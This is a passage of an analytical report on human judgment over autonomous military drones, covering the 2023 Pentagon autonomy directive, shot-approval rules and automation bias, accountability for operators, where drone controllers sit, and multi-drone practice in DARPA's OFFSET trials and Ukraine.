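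A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a target group, but a type of aircraft does not. The pilot in the example may mark four fighters flying together, but an order to attack any fighter of the same model would make the drone an autonomous weapon.

| Arrangement | What the human has selected | Longest gap between decision and impact in the example | Category in the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
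| Approval of each shot | One aircraft | 1 minute | Semi-autonomous |
| Approval of a target set | Four particular aircraft | 5 minutes | Semi-autonomous |
| Preset limits | An area, a time and a description | Hours | Autonomous, even with a veto |

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Among other things, the reviewers must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator for input. This seems to mean that a CCA that loses its datalink halfway through attacking a set of targets should hold fire if the delay would take it past those limits.

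The senior review has exceptions. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed aircraft against sudden or massed attacks by "materiel targets", meaning equipment, not people. A CCA that shot down missiles on their way to an F-22 might qualify. Another exception covers the defense of drones. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

So the Air Force has promised more than the directive requires. That is somewhat reassuring, but the Air Force can drop a promise made in a press release much more easily than the Pentagon can rewrite a directive. The difference between a target set and preset limits may also be only a setting in the drone's software. Just Security, a law and policy website, noted in July 2026 that the military fields some weapons capable of full autonomy as semi-autonomous ones, and that only doctrine and policy restrict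 them to that role. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one, but a weapon with that capability would work without the approval.

### What counts as appropriate judgment

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for updating the text in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies.

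Some flexibility is sensible. A crew defending a ship against twenty incoming missiles can't examine each one, but a pilot looking at an unidentified aircraft near an airline route should examine it closely. A fixed rule, such as ten seconds of human thought per shot, would be too slow for the ship's crew and possibly too lax for the pilot. But a standard flexible enough to fit any case makes violations hard to identify. If a pilot approves forty shots in two minutes without reading the evidence, the phrase "appropriate levels" is too vague to determine whether anyone has broken the rule.

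American allies also leave the difficult question of what counts as "appropriate" to whoever interprets their standards. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and refers to "context-appropriate human involvement", while NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Another criticism is that the rules focus on the wrong object. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is somewhat persuasive for CCAs, because the software chooses and labels the contacts that a pilot sees. A review that starts with the missile and the approval button could miss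 the software that did most of the target selection.

The directive's January 2023 definitions may no longer be in force. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. A revision could matter a lot to CCA pilots even if it kept the phrase about human judgment. For example, if "specific target group" came to include every enemy fighter in an area, the order with preset limits would become semi-autonomous without any change to the drone.

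Congress has also been considering rules. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reports, but the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. A law would be harder for the Pentagon to change than its own directive, but the directive's wording would be just as vague in a law.

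### Consent and exception under time pressure

The approval rule also affects how much judgment a pilot exercises over a shot. The older drone experiments by Heath Ruff and Robert Dunlap both gave some reason to require the operator's approval.

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, studied the closely related job of redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When an urgent target appears, a controller has to choose which missile to send to it. The chosen missile will no longer hit its original target, and it may not reach the new one if it is short of fuel.

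The interface Cummings describes used two screens to help the controller make this choice. One showed the missiles and targets on a terrain map, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other supported the retargeting decision and the controller's messages to colleagues. Some people in the simulations concentrated on answering messages and delayed retargeting. A CCA pilot with a busy radio could easily do the same.

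Early tests of a decision aid for Tomahawk controllers showed a potential for automation bias, and more automation didn't necessarily improve the controllers' performance. The effect of time pressure is less clear. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people used the automation significantly more often when they were short of time, but they didn't significantly change how they solved the problem. This fits the earlier evidence that busy people don't just accept whatever the software suggests. If the software is right, it is reasonable to use it more when time is short.

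Cummings and Mitchell's study of people supervising several uncrewed aircraft at once offers the most direct result about the approval rule. Operators showed signs of automation bias when their decision aid acted unless they vetoed it. Operators at the limit of their capacity also used two very different strategies for managing the aircraft, and one worked better than the other. An air force that tested an approval rule only on average performance might therefore miss that it suits some pilots and badly fails others.

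Suppose the drones' software proposes 100 shots, 95 at enemies and five at friendly or civilian aircraft. The pilot has time to examine 60 percent of each kind. Of those, the pilot approves all the correct shots and catches 80 percent of the mistakes.

| Approval rule and what the pilot does | Shots at enemies | Shots at the wrong aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, and unexamined requests expire | 57 | 0.6 |
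| Exception, and unexamined shots go ahead | 95 | 2.6 |
| Consent, but the pilot approves unexamined requests to clear the screen | 95 | 2.6 |

Consent prevents two mistaken shots out of every hundred proposals, but the drones also miss 38 chances to shoot at an enemy. Exception may well save more lives if those enemies are missiles heading for the radar plane, but consent is clearly better if they are distant aircraft that the pilot could deal with later. The choice depends on the kind of target and what else is nearby, and a pilot could set different rules for different parts of a mission.

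The bottom row matters most for the Air Force's promise. A pilot who taps "approve" without looking gets the same results as one who lets the drones fire by default. Officials could truthfully report that a human authorized every shot, even though human judgment contributed nothing to 40 percent of them. Requiring consent protects people only if pilots let a request expire when they have no time to look at it, and they will be reluctant to do that if their superiors judge missed shots more harshly than unread approvals.

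These experiments have limits. The Tomahawk work is about twenty years old and involved ground targets, which mostly pose no danger to the person making the decision. Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator study was much closer to a CCA pilot's job, but its participants had to decide on every attack themselves, so it can't show whether they would have caught more mistakes under one rule than the other.

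### The moral crumple zone

Suppose one of the 2.6 mistaken shots kills the crew of a friendly jet, and the recording shows that the F-22 pilot tapped "approve" four seconds after the request appeared. Investigators can then identify who approved the shot and when.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organizations behind it. Engineers and officers, not the F-22 pilot, wrote the software that labeled the jet hostile, chose the number of drones, and decided that a red symbol on the tablet was enough evidence. Their part is much harder to see than the pilot's in a recording of the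 last four seconds.

Approving each shot gives the pilot the best chance of preventing a mistake when there is time to think. When there isn't, it may be the arrangement most likely to make the pilot a crumple zone, because the pilot has approved every missile, with or without any real choice. With preset limits, it is clearer that the people who wrote the limits should answer for the outcome, since they had hours to think about them.

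The official told NOTUS that the Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command, not the software, responsible for using AI lawfully. But that chain runs from a captain in a cockpit to the Secretary of Defense, and Elish worries that the people at the bottom will get the blame.

Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that an interface can become a "moral buffer", which gives people psychological distance from the harm they cause and lets them treat the computer as the authority. A pilot might therefore feel less responsible than usual before firing but receive more of the blame than usual afterwards, when it is too late for blame to make anyone more careful.

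### Answering for orders

Defenders of the commander view can fairly reply that commanders answer for the orders they give and the limits they set, even though they don't control every action that follows. An artillery officer who orders a barrage on a town can't escape blame by pointing out that other people aimed the guns. Likewise, a pilot who tells two drones to attack anything fast-moving along an airliner's route is at fault if they hit the airliner, even though software chose the moment to fire.

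This seems right, and it would be strange to let pilots take credit for commanding drones while refusing any responsibility for what the drones do. But we hold the artillery officer responsible because the officer knew what shells do and could have given a different order. For the same reasoning to cover a CCA pilot, the pilot has to know and be able to do several things:

- know what an approval covers, such as one missile or four, and what the drone will do with it if the link fails
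- understand how the software identifies targets and in which situations it tends to be wrong
- have enough time and independent information to judge the evidence
- be able to narrow, withdraw or refuse the order, and know the last moment at which that still works
- be free to reject limits that somebody else wrote, before takeoff or when taking over a drone in flight, without ruining a career

A pilot who meets these conditions and gives a reckless order deserves the blame. If some conditions are missing, part of the blame should move to whoever left them out. For example, if a pilot intends one shot but was never told that the drones treat one tap as permission to fire four missiles, the pilot is responsible for the intended shot and someone else for the other three.

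The 2023 directive covers a good part of this list. It requires displays to show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform, and to provide feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and make sure they understand what the autonomy can't do. The directive is much weaker on time. It sets no minimum number of seconds per decision and no maximum number of drones per person, so an air force could meet every display requirement and still give a pilot more requests than anyone could read.

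Training won't make up for a poor display either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that users' misunderstanding of a system contributes significantly to harmful incidents, and recommends qualification standards for how well they understand it. But it also concludes, from a comparison of Airbus and Boeing cockpits, that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots.

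A congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 that, according to officials, military AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons for recognizing targets. The finding makes it harder to assume that a pilot's training and displays meet the standard just because the standard exists, though it isn't specific to CCAs.

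Investigators could test fairly directly whether a pilot had a real choice by putting twenty other trained pilots in a simulator with the same display, workload and four seconds to decide, without telling them what happened. If eighteen refuse the shot, the original pilot probably made a bad decision. If eighteen approve it, the fault lies mainly with the people who designed the display, set the number of drones or chose the time limit. An air force could run the same test before the drones carry live missiles, when it can still change the display and nobody has died.

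## Whether the manager should also fly a fighter

A pilot who has four seconds to judge a shot might have twenty if someone else flew the jet. In the Air Force's computer model of air combat, average workload fell by more than half when the simulated pilot stopped fighting and only directed drones. One remedy for overload is therefore to have someone who isn't flying a fighter direct the drones. That person could sit in the fighter's back seat, aboard a larger command aircraft, or on the ground.

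Moving the manager away from the fight has disadvantages. A pilot twenty miles from a drone needs only a short radio link, knows what is happening nearby, and may die from a bad order. But that pilot may also have to dodge a missile halfway through giving an order. A controller two hundred miles back has more attention to spare and colleagues to ask, but depends on a longer link that an enemy will try to jam.

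A radio signal sent from ten times as far away with the same equipment arrives a hundred times weaker, so a jammer needs only a hundredth of the power to drown it out. Bigger antennas, relay aircraft and satellites can make up for some of this loss, but relays and satellites give the enemy more to attack. The curve of the earth also blocks a direct signal between a ground antenna and a drone at 40,000 feet beyond roughly 280 miles.

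A CCA can tolerate a bad link better than a Reaper because nobody steers the CCA. If a drone already has orders to stay between an enemy and a helicopter, ten seconds without contact may do no harm. Losing contact is much more serious if those orders have just become wrong, or if the drone needs permission to fire.

### CSIS on cockpits and command centers

In *Cockpit or Command Center* (CSIS, 2024), Benjamin Jensen and three American colonels treat the choice as a trade-off between "tactical responsiveness," which means adjusting quickly to events in a fight, and "operational effectiveness," which means concentrating aircraft where the whole campaign needs them. They worked through a fictional war against an equally strong enemy and concluded that the best place for control depends on the mission.

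| Mission | Who would direct the drones | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting enemy fighters or attacking air defenses | The pilot leading the mission | The situation changes quickly |
| Defending a large area against aircraft and missiles | A command aircraft or ground center | The drones have to work with ships and ground-based missiles |
| Planned attacks on supply lines | A ground center | The attacks have to fit in with other long-range weapons |
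| Searching an area for moving ground targets | The pilot leading the mission | Nobody knows in advance where the targets will be |
| Attacks close to friendly troops | A soldier on the ground who directs air strikes | The ground battle is chaotic, and plans have to change with it |

In one example, two F-35s, each with four drones, hunt enemy fighters. The leader learns that there are more enemies than expected, orders the drones to jam and harass them, and pulls the crewed jets back to regroup. In another, during a similar hunt, a commander at a command post learns that enemy fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles from the F-35s. The commander sends the drones to protect it, and the F-35s continue at greater risk.

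The second example is a good argument for control from the ground, because the F-35 pilots might not have known about the distant threat and had good reason to keep their drones. But both examples are invented, and CSIS didn't measure how well anyone did the job. It warns that drones that can't adapt will give pilots more information than they can process, "especially amid physical stress and fear". Yet it also imagines one fighter working with ten drones, far more than operators handled well in the older experiment on attacking air defenses. CSIS also doesn't consider whether the fighter should have one seat or two.

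### The pilot of a single-seat fighter

The US Air Force is starting with single-seat fighters, the F-22 and F-35. Kuper's (2025) *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* quotes OJ Sanchez, who runs the Lockheed Martin division behind the first F-22 test, calling it a breakthrough in which "single-seat aircraft command and control drones". In a simulator, the Navy has tried the harder task of having F-35 pilots control several CCAs at once with tablets, as Seapower's *F-35 Pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics* reports. A simulator can reproduce much of a pilot's workload, but it can't reproduce the physical strain of hard turns or the fear a pilot feels.

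A pilot who shares the danger has a strong reason to give good orders, but the danger also distracts the pilot. The drones will probably need the most help when an enemy is shooting at the fighter. Each order the pilot transmits could also help an enemy locate a stealth aircraft. At the AFA panel, Lieutenant Colonel Jensen of the CCA tactics unit said the cognitive burden of managing other aircraft in a formation was "quite high", though he expected better autonomy to reduce it.

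DARPA's claim that the pilot becomes a commander best fits a manager who also flies a fighter. But overload is most likely to reduce that pilot to monitoring the autonomous aircraft instead of commanding them.

### A second crew member

In a two-seat fighter, one person can fly while the other directs the drones. The two crew members share the same danger and can talk over an intercom that the enemy cannot jam.

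China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, the J-20S. Janes reports that its state-owned maker, AVIC, says it could serve as a tactical command aircraft. *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025) describes a plan in which AI helps the person in the rear seat process information and control several drones in real time. The drones would fly ahead into the most dangerous airspace while the J-20S stayed well behind. Aita relies mostly on a military parade, an air show and statements by Chinese officials. These sources are good evidence of what China intends, but they give little indication of how well a J-20S crew can do the job.

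No Western stealth fighter will be able to divide the work this way in the medium term, according to Airforce Technology's *China declassifies world first fifth generation stealth fighter variant*. The US does have the F-15EX, an older design with a rear seat and a large display. FlightGlobal reports that Brian Hartwig, a Boeing executive and former Navy fighter pilot, said at the Dubai air show that this seat would be useful for managing CCAs, particularly while their autonomy is immature. Boeing makes both the F-15EX and the Ghost Bat, so it has an obvious interest in the idea, but less capable software does need more help from people.

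An F-15EX and an MQ-28 drone flew together over the Philippine Sea during the 2026 Valiant Shield exercise. D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together*, says it is unclear whether the F-15EX crew took control of the drone. Lockheed's test with a battle manager aboard an L-39 trainer is a firmer precedent, though an L-39 is a much simpler aircraft than a fighter in combat.

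A two-person crew might keep the fighter in the battle with a workload as low as that of the simulated pilot who stopped fighting, but the Air Force's model didn't include such a crew.

If a second person managed the drones from the back seat, the air force would have to train twice as many people per fighter, and could lose both if an enemy shot it down. The pilot and manager would also have to keep each other informed, or the manager may send a drone across the path the pilot is about to take. The F-15EX, which has two seats, isn't stealthy, so it may have to stay farther from the enemy, which would lengthen its link to the drones.

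In a two-seat fighter, the drones' commander may not be the pilot. If the person in the back seat sets the drones' aims and authorizes their shots, the pilot still mostly operates the aircraft.

### Controllers aboard a command aircraft

Australia has done the most informative public tests of control from a larger aircraft. It used the E-7A Wedgetail, a radar plane that Boeing builds from an airliner. In a trial that Boeing (2025) announced that June, one operator aboard an E-7A directed two flying Ghost Bats and a simulated third against an airborne target. The F-22 flights each used only one drone.

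In December 2025, Australia announced that a Ghost Bat had shot down a target with an AIM-120 missile. Boeing describes the sequence:

1. The Ghost Bat, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate locations.
2. An operator on the E-7A took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, which meant overseeing its safety and the attack.
3. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the Ghost Bat, then identified and tracked the target.
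4. The three aircraft shared the targeting data.
5. The Ghost Bat changed position, received authorization from the E-7A and fired.

The target was an Australian-made jet drone, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025). This was seven months before the YFQ-44A's shot at a simulated target, so the American test was a first only for the US program.

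Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, who heads Australia's air force, called the MQ-28's shootdown of a drone "a full combat replication test" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*. The test showed that one aircraft can find a target, another can authorize the attack and a third can fire. But this was a planned shot on a test range, so the operator authorizing it had little reason to question the Super Hornet's identification of the target. In combat, that operator would be approving a shot based partly on what another crew had seen.

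An E-7 has a crew of 19, including specialists who analyze sensor data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Zeroes Out E-7 in Budget, Leaving Its Future Uncertain*. One crew member could watch a doubtful contact while another dealt with a drone short of fuel. But Chinese air defenses and fighters would concentrate on such aircraft, according to the same article. Shooting one down could kill the whole crew and leave many drones without a manager. Doubts about whether the plane could survive, along with rising prices, led the Pentagon to try to cancel its E-7 program, Breaking Defense reported. Keeping the plane farther back would make it safer but its links easier to jam.

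Having battle managers direct the drones weakens DARPA's claim more than adding a second seat does. Air forces already have these managers, who work at consoles and don't fly. With automation, they would command more drones, and the fighter pilot's job might hardly change. In the Australian test, the Super Hornet's crew supplied the target and the E-7A operator made the decision.

### Controllers on the ground

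A ground controller can call on a large staff and hand over to a replacement when tired. CSIS also points to economies of scale, since a center with a view of the whole campaign can move drones where they are most useful. The US has long directed Reapers from the ground, though mostly in places where nobody could seriously threaten the aircraft or their communications links.

The Air Force has tried portable command posts for CCAs. Its earlier test with a pilot in a parked F-35, which Trimble's *Debrief* also describes, showed that the fighter's equipment worked. But the pilot didn't have to fly the jet, so the workload was closer to that of ground control. The Navy chose the MD-5 ground control station for its MQ-25 refueling drone and plans to use it for later uncrewed aircraft too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Wants Its Carrier Air Wing 60% Uncrewed*.

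Jamming is the main objection to managing the drones from the ground, but even when the link works, decisions can come too slowly if they all have to pass through a busy headquarters. *Human on the Loop*, an essay from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited air power center, argues for moving battle management down to the fighter cockpit when necessary, with software to help the pilot decide. Ground controllers also face the long stretches of boredom that troubled Patriot crews.

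When someone on the ground commands the drones, a fighter pilot flying with them can ask for help but has less authority over the drones than a flight lead has over human wingmen.

### Passing control from one person to another

An air force can move control of a drone from one place to another during a flight. U.S. Air Force slides from 2026 describe "roles-based" control, in which maintenance crews launch a CCA, command centers monitor it, and crews of several kinds of aircraft can give it tactical orders. Near an airfield, air traffic controllers or the drone's own software take over. Boeing has described a similar sequence for the Ghost Bat, in which a launch operator hands control to the crew of an E-7A, F-35A or F/A-18F, according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test*.

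This lets an overloaded pilot pass drones to a controller, or a controller with a failing link pass them to a pilot. But the new manager may not learn everything the previous one knew.

Suppose an E-7 controller has authorized two drones to attack four enemy fighters. Jamming gets worse, so the controller hands the drones to an F-22 pilot. Software can transfer the drones' tasks, fuel levels, limits and targets in a moment. It doesn't transfer a radio call from a minute ago, in which a friendly pilot reported chasing one of the four fighters. The controller who heard that call can no longer redirect the drones, and the F-22 pilot doesn't know there is a reason to.

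When two pilots share an aircraft, one says aloud who has the controls and the other confirms. The same habit would help ensure that exactly one person is directing a drone, but the F-22 pilot wouldn't learn about the chase from it. A safer rule would suspend every permission to fire at handover until the new manager renews it. The pilot would then have to look at the four contacts again and might ask whether anything had changed. The pilot may not have time for this if an emergency caused the handover. The jamming could also cut off the controller before the handover is complete.

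### What the US services have chosen

In early 2023, General CQ Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff, asked whether people could direct CCAs from a KC-46 refueling tanker, an E-7 or a fighter cockpit, Air Force Times reported. The Air Force has since settled on fighter pilots as the first airborne managers, but it is also preparing to transfer control between people. Colonel Helfrich told the AFA panel that his job includes making sure the drones can communicate with every place a "quarterback" might sit. He also said CCAs won't have to use the same airfields as crewed aircraft, so somebody other than the fighter pilot will often have to oversee the drones until they meet the fighter.

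Whether American E-7 crews will direct CCAs is less certain. The Air Force had seven E-7s under contract by the end of April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meink*. The Pentagon had left the plane out of its 2027 budget request but added money for it in May (AFA, 2026). The contract and the added money keep the option open without committing the Air Force to it. The Navy is pursuing both cockpit and ground control, and all three services that fly fighters want to be able to exchange drones.

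Trevithick described the Emerald Flag exercise as a new opportunity to test CCAs with crewed aircraft. Such exercises could show how well handovers work when everyone is busy and help settle who gets the drones when two people need them. The Air Force's slides list several kinds of controller but don't specify whose order prevails if an F-22 pilot needs two drones for a fight and a command center wants them elsewhere. In CSIS's example, the command center takes them. Under that rule, a pilot would have to plan each fight knowing that half the formation might leave.

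## Soldiers who direct groups of drones and ground robots

Soldiers who direct drones and ground robots usually don't have to fly a jet at the same time. If flying is what overloads a pilot, a soldier should be able to direct far more machines than a pilot can. The machines are also much cheaper than a CCA, so losing a few matters less.

However, people on the ground are harder to identify than aircraft, which cross mostly empty sky and may answer an IFF query. A person in a doorway carries no transponder and may be a soldier, a civilian or someone trying to surrender.

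### A robot swarm at Fort Campbell

The best test of how many machines one person can direct on land comes from DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET), which held six exercises in mock towns at US Army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), who belonged to one of the two teams that built and flew swarms, report on the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They conclude that one person can.

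Their swarm consisted of quadcopters and small ground rovers that cost about $750 to $3,900 each. In a typical mission, the robots surveyed buildings for clues, used the clues to find an important target, and then secured it. Simulated enemies and bombs could "neutralize" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a medic revived it.

Field data like these are rare. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous machines, most of them conducted in laboratories. The OFFSET team recorded twelve shifts, but rain moved four of them to a hotel conference room, where all the robots were simulated.

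The figure of 100 also includes simulated robots. In the recorded shifts, no single commander sent out more than 93 real ones. In the most closely studied shift, one commander deployed 103 different vehicles over two hours, but some were simulated and they weren't all moving at once. That is still far more than in the older combat experiments, where operators did much worse with more than about five drones.

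### The swarm commander's work

The "swarm commander" stood in an upstairs room, wearing a virtual-reality headset, with no direct view of the robots. The headset displayed a model of the town with a symbol for each robot. A shift went roughly like this:

1. The commander loaded a mission plan that the team had written beforehand and pressed a virtual button to start its first phase.
2. The robots planned their own routes and set off. If they blocked one another for long, the commander nudged or stopped some of them.
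3. The commander issued extra orders, called tactics, by pointing at a place on the model and choosing from a menu. One tactic was to survey the outside of a building.
4. The system gave alerts, such as a spoken "Surveil failed", and the commander sent other robots or called some home.
5. When the robots had found enough clues, the commander started the next phase.

For each tactic, the commander could name particular robots or let the software pick nearby ones with the right equipment. Directing robots this way is much like calling plays in Playbook. Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

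| | CCA pilot | OFFSET swarm commander |
|---|---|---|
| Machines directed | One in the F-22 flights | Dozens |
| Price of each machine | Up to about $30 million | About $750 to $3,900 |
| Other work | Flying a fighter | Talking to colleagues |
| Typical order | Patrol this area | Survey this building |
| If one machine fails | The team loses much of its strength | Another can usually take its place |
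| Civilians | Usually far away | In the same street, in a real war |

The commanders made fewer of the decisions than their title suggests. A colleague often chose the plan or tactic and radioed it to them. One commander told Adams and colleagues that running a mission plan took fairly little work, but that there was no real way to amend the plan when new intelligence arrived. The commander could only respond with extra tactics.

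Another OFFSET team used the title "swarm commander" for a different job. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes a commander who set objectives and revised the plan, while a separate "swarm operator" directly commanded the robots. The team compared its commander to a platoon or company leader. The Army had no specialty for swarm operators, so the team expected the operator's job to fit existing specialties, such as operating a single drone. By these definitions, the person in the headset at Fort Campbell was closer to an operator.

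The one person directing the group also had a good deal of help from other team members. They watched for safety hazards, ran the computer that relayed the orders, and changed the quadcopters' batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

### Half an hour of overload

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload with sensors. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, listening, speaking and physical load. Every five seconds, the researchers combined the estimates into a score from 0 to 100, and they counted 60 or more as overload. They couldn't fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so for visual load they used an average from a model of someone supervising a single drone.

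The score reached overload in 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, which is about 3 percent, or roughly half an hour out of seventeen hours. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds.

The cellular network that linked the robots had been failing since the shift began, and during that spell the commander was trying to issue orders while the team restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles. The number of robots doesn't explain the spell, because half an hour later the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work and the score mostly stayed in the normal range. Simulated vehicles are easier to manage than real ones, though, because they never block one another.

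The second-longest spell lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds and came the day before, while the commander was working out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose the robots. The software sometimes mixed real and simulated vehicles, so the commander had to pick out simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Picking robots individually left no attention for "any higher level tasks". This is good support for the view that the role depends on how tasks are delegated, because the same person, with the same swarm, had attention for the mission only when delegation worked.

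The 3 percent figure could be too high, because stress can inflate such scores. More than half of the overload on the worst day came in the 35 minutes when important visitors were watching. The estimates of physical load also sometimes reached overload when the commander was hardly exerting any effort. But the figure could be too low, because the job was mostly looking and an average value for visual load doesn't show the moments when there was too much to see.

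The commanders' own accounts don't match the scores very well either. The commander with 263 of the 377 overload estimates didn't recall being too overloaded to perform well, while the one who felt "red lined" had only 114.

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, so a few minutes above the overload threshold didn't make the swarm unmanageable. But they don't compare the commanders' decisions during overload with those made at other times. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so a soldier with a few weeks' training might cope much less well.

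On the windy second-to-last day, one of the commander's decisions showed calibrated trust. Several quadcopters of the same old model fell out of the sky, and the commander tried to recall every drone of that model. Distrusting them all was sensible because the others probably shared the weakness. But the commander couldn't give the order until the robots' position data came back after an outage, which had only just happened.

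### Printed targets

OFFSET left out the hardest part of directing armed machines, which is identifying enemies, civilians and bombs. Printed patterns on walls and boxes, similar to QR codes, represented them. When a robot's camera read a pattern, the software looked up what it stood for. DARPA did this so that teams could concentrate on increasing the number of robots.

A commander therefore never had to decide whether an "enemy" was really an enemy, and would have had trouble checking. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. Indoors, the robots had no connection at all. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that recognition software with a higher error rate could add to the commander's workload.

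The exercises are strong evidence that one trained person can give tasks to dozens of robots and keep track of them, but they provide no evidence that that person could also judge dozens of targets.

### Several drones per operator in Ukraine

Ukraine has the most practical experience directing such groups, largely because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone reports in *'We don't have infantry'* (2026) that machines increasingly hold its front line. Its forces now use several methods that let one operator run a group of drones.

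The clearest case is cargo delivery. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones fly there without GPS, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't give the size of the groups or the number of drones lost, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from needing fewer pilots.

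Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber drone unit, uses a similar method for attacks. Its targets can be more than 25 minutes' flight away, and a pilot flying by hand spends most of the mission getting there and back. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, route-planning software lets the unit assign up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up its strike.

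Software from Swarmer leaves more of the attack to the drones. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a typical mission in which a reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two armed drones follow. The operator marks the area to attack, and the drones determine which one strikes and when.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025) reports that one unit had used Swarmer's software more than 100 times, usually with three drones, and that other units had launched up to eight at once. A mission needs a planner, a navigator and an operator, compared with nine people without the software. A three-drone mission therefore still needs one person per drone. Swarmer has said one operator could control 20 or more drones, although DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record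 Defense Tech Funding* (2025) notes that the numbers are lower in practice.

Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that some writers describe this as testing swarms and others as using them routinely. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, says Ukraine hasn't used swarms on any meaningful scale. RUSI reserves "swarm" for groups that react collectively to new situations, and prefers "single operator, multi-platform" for current technology. That term seems to describe most Ukrainian practice better, since cargo drones on separate routes don't need to react to one another.

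Ground robots are less autonomous than drones. Euromaidan Press reports that robots from the Ukrainian company DevDroid cross only short stretches without a radio link before an operator takes over again, because frontline roads are cratered and unmarked. A soldier who directs ground robots in Ukraine may therefore still do much of the driving. OFFSET's rovers, by contrast, drove on the roads of a training town and had a detailed map of its obstacles.

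### Trials in the United States and Britain

The American programs are mostly at an earlier stage. In May 2026, TWZ reported plans for a demonstration that fall in which one operator would direct a swarm of LUCAS attack drones running Shield AI's Hivemind, software that has also flown CCAs. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) describes a separate Pentagon program, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, to find software that can direct aircraft, ground vehicles and boats from different makers as one team. It began as a competition in January 2026, and by November the Pentagon hadn't published the results. An officer involved said the software would reduce operators' workload but gave no figures.

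Britain is interested too. Janes saw a company demonstrate software meant to let one operator supervise several systems. The demonstration was set in a future armored brigade.

| What one person directs | Number of machines | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo drones | Not disclosed | In use at the front |
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5 | In use |
| Drones with Swarmer software | Usually 3, up to 8 | In combat use on a small scale |
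| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Several | In development in April 2026 |
| LUCAS attack drones | Not disclosed | Demonstration planned for fall 2026 |
| Mixed fleet under the Orchestrator | Not disclosed | Competition, results not yet public |

The interceptor figures in the table come from RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026). In real combat attacks, one operator directs three to eight drones, which is much closer to the limits found in older laboratory studies than to the dozens in OFFSET.

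### Orders in plain language

The Orchestrator announcement doesn't specify how operators would give orders. Speech is an attractive choice because soldiers already give orders to people by talking, and they may be carrying a rifle and watching a street. But spoken orders leave out a lot of information.

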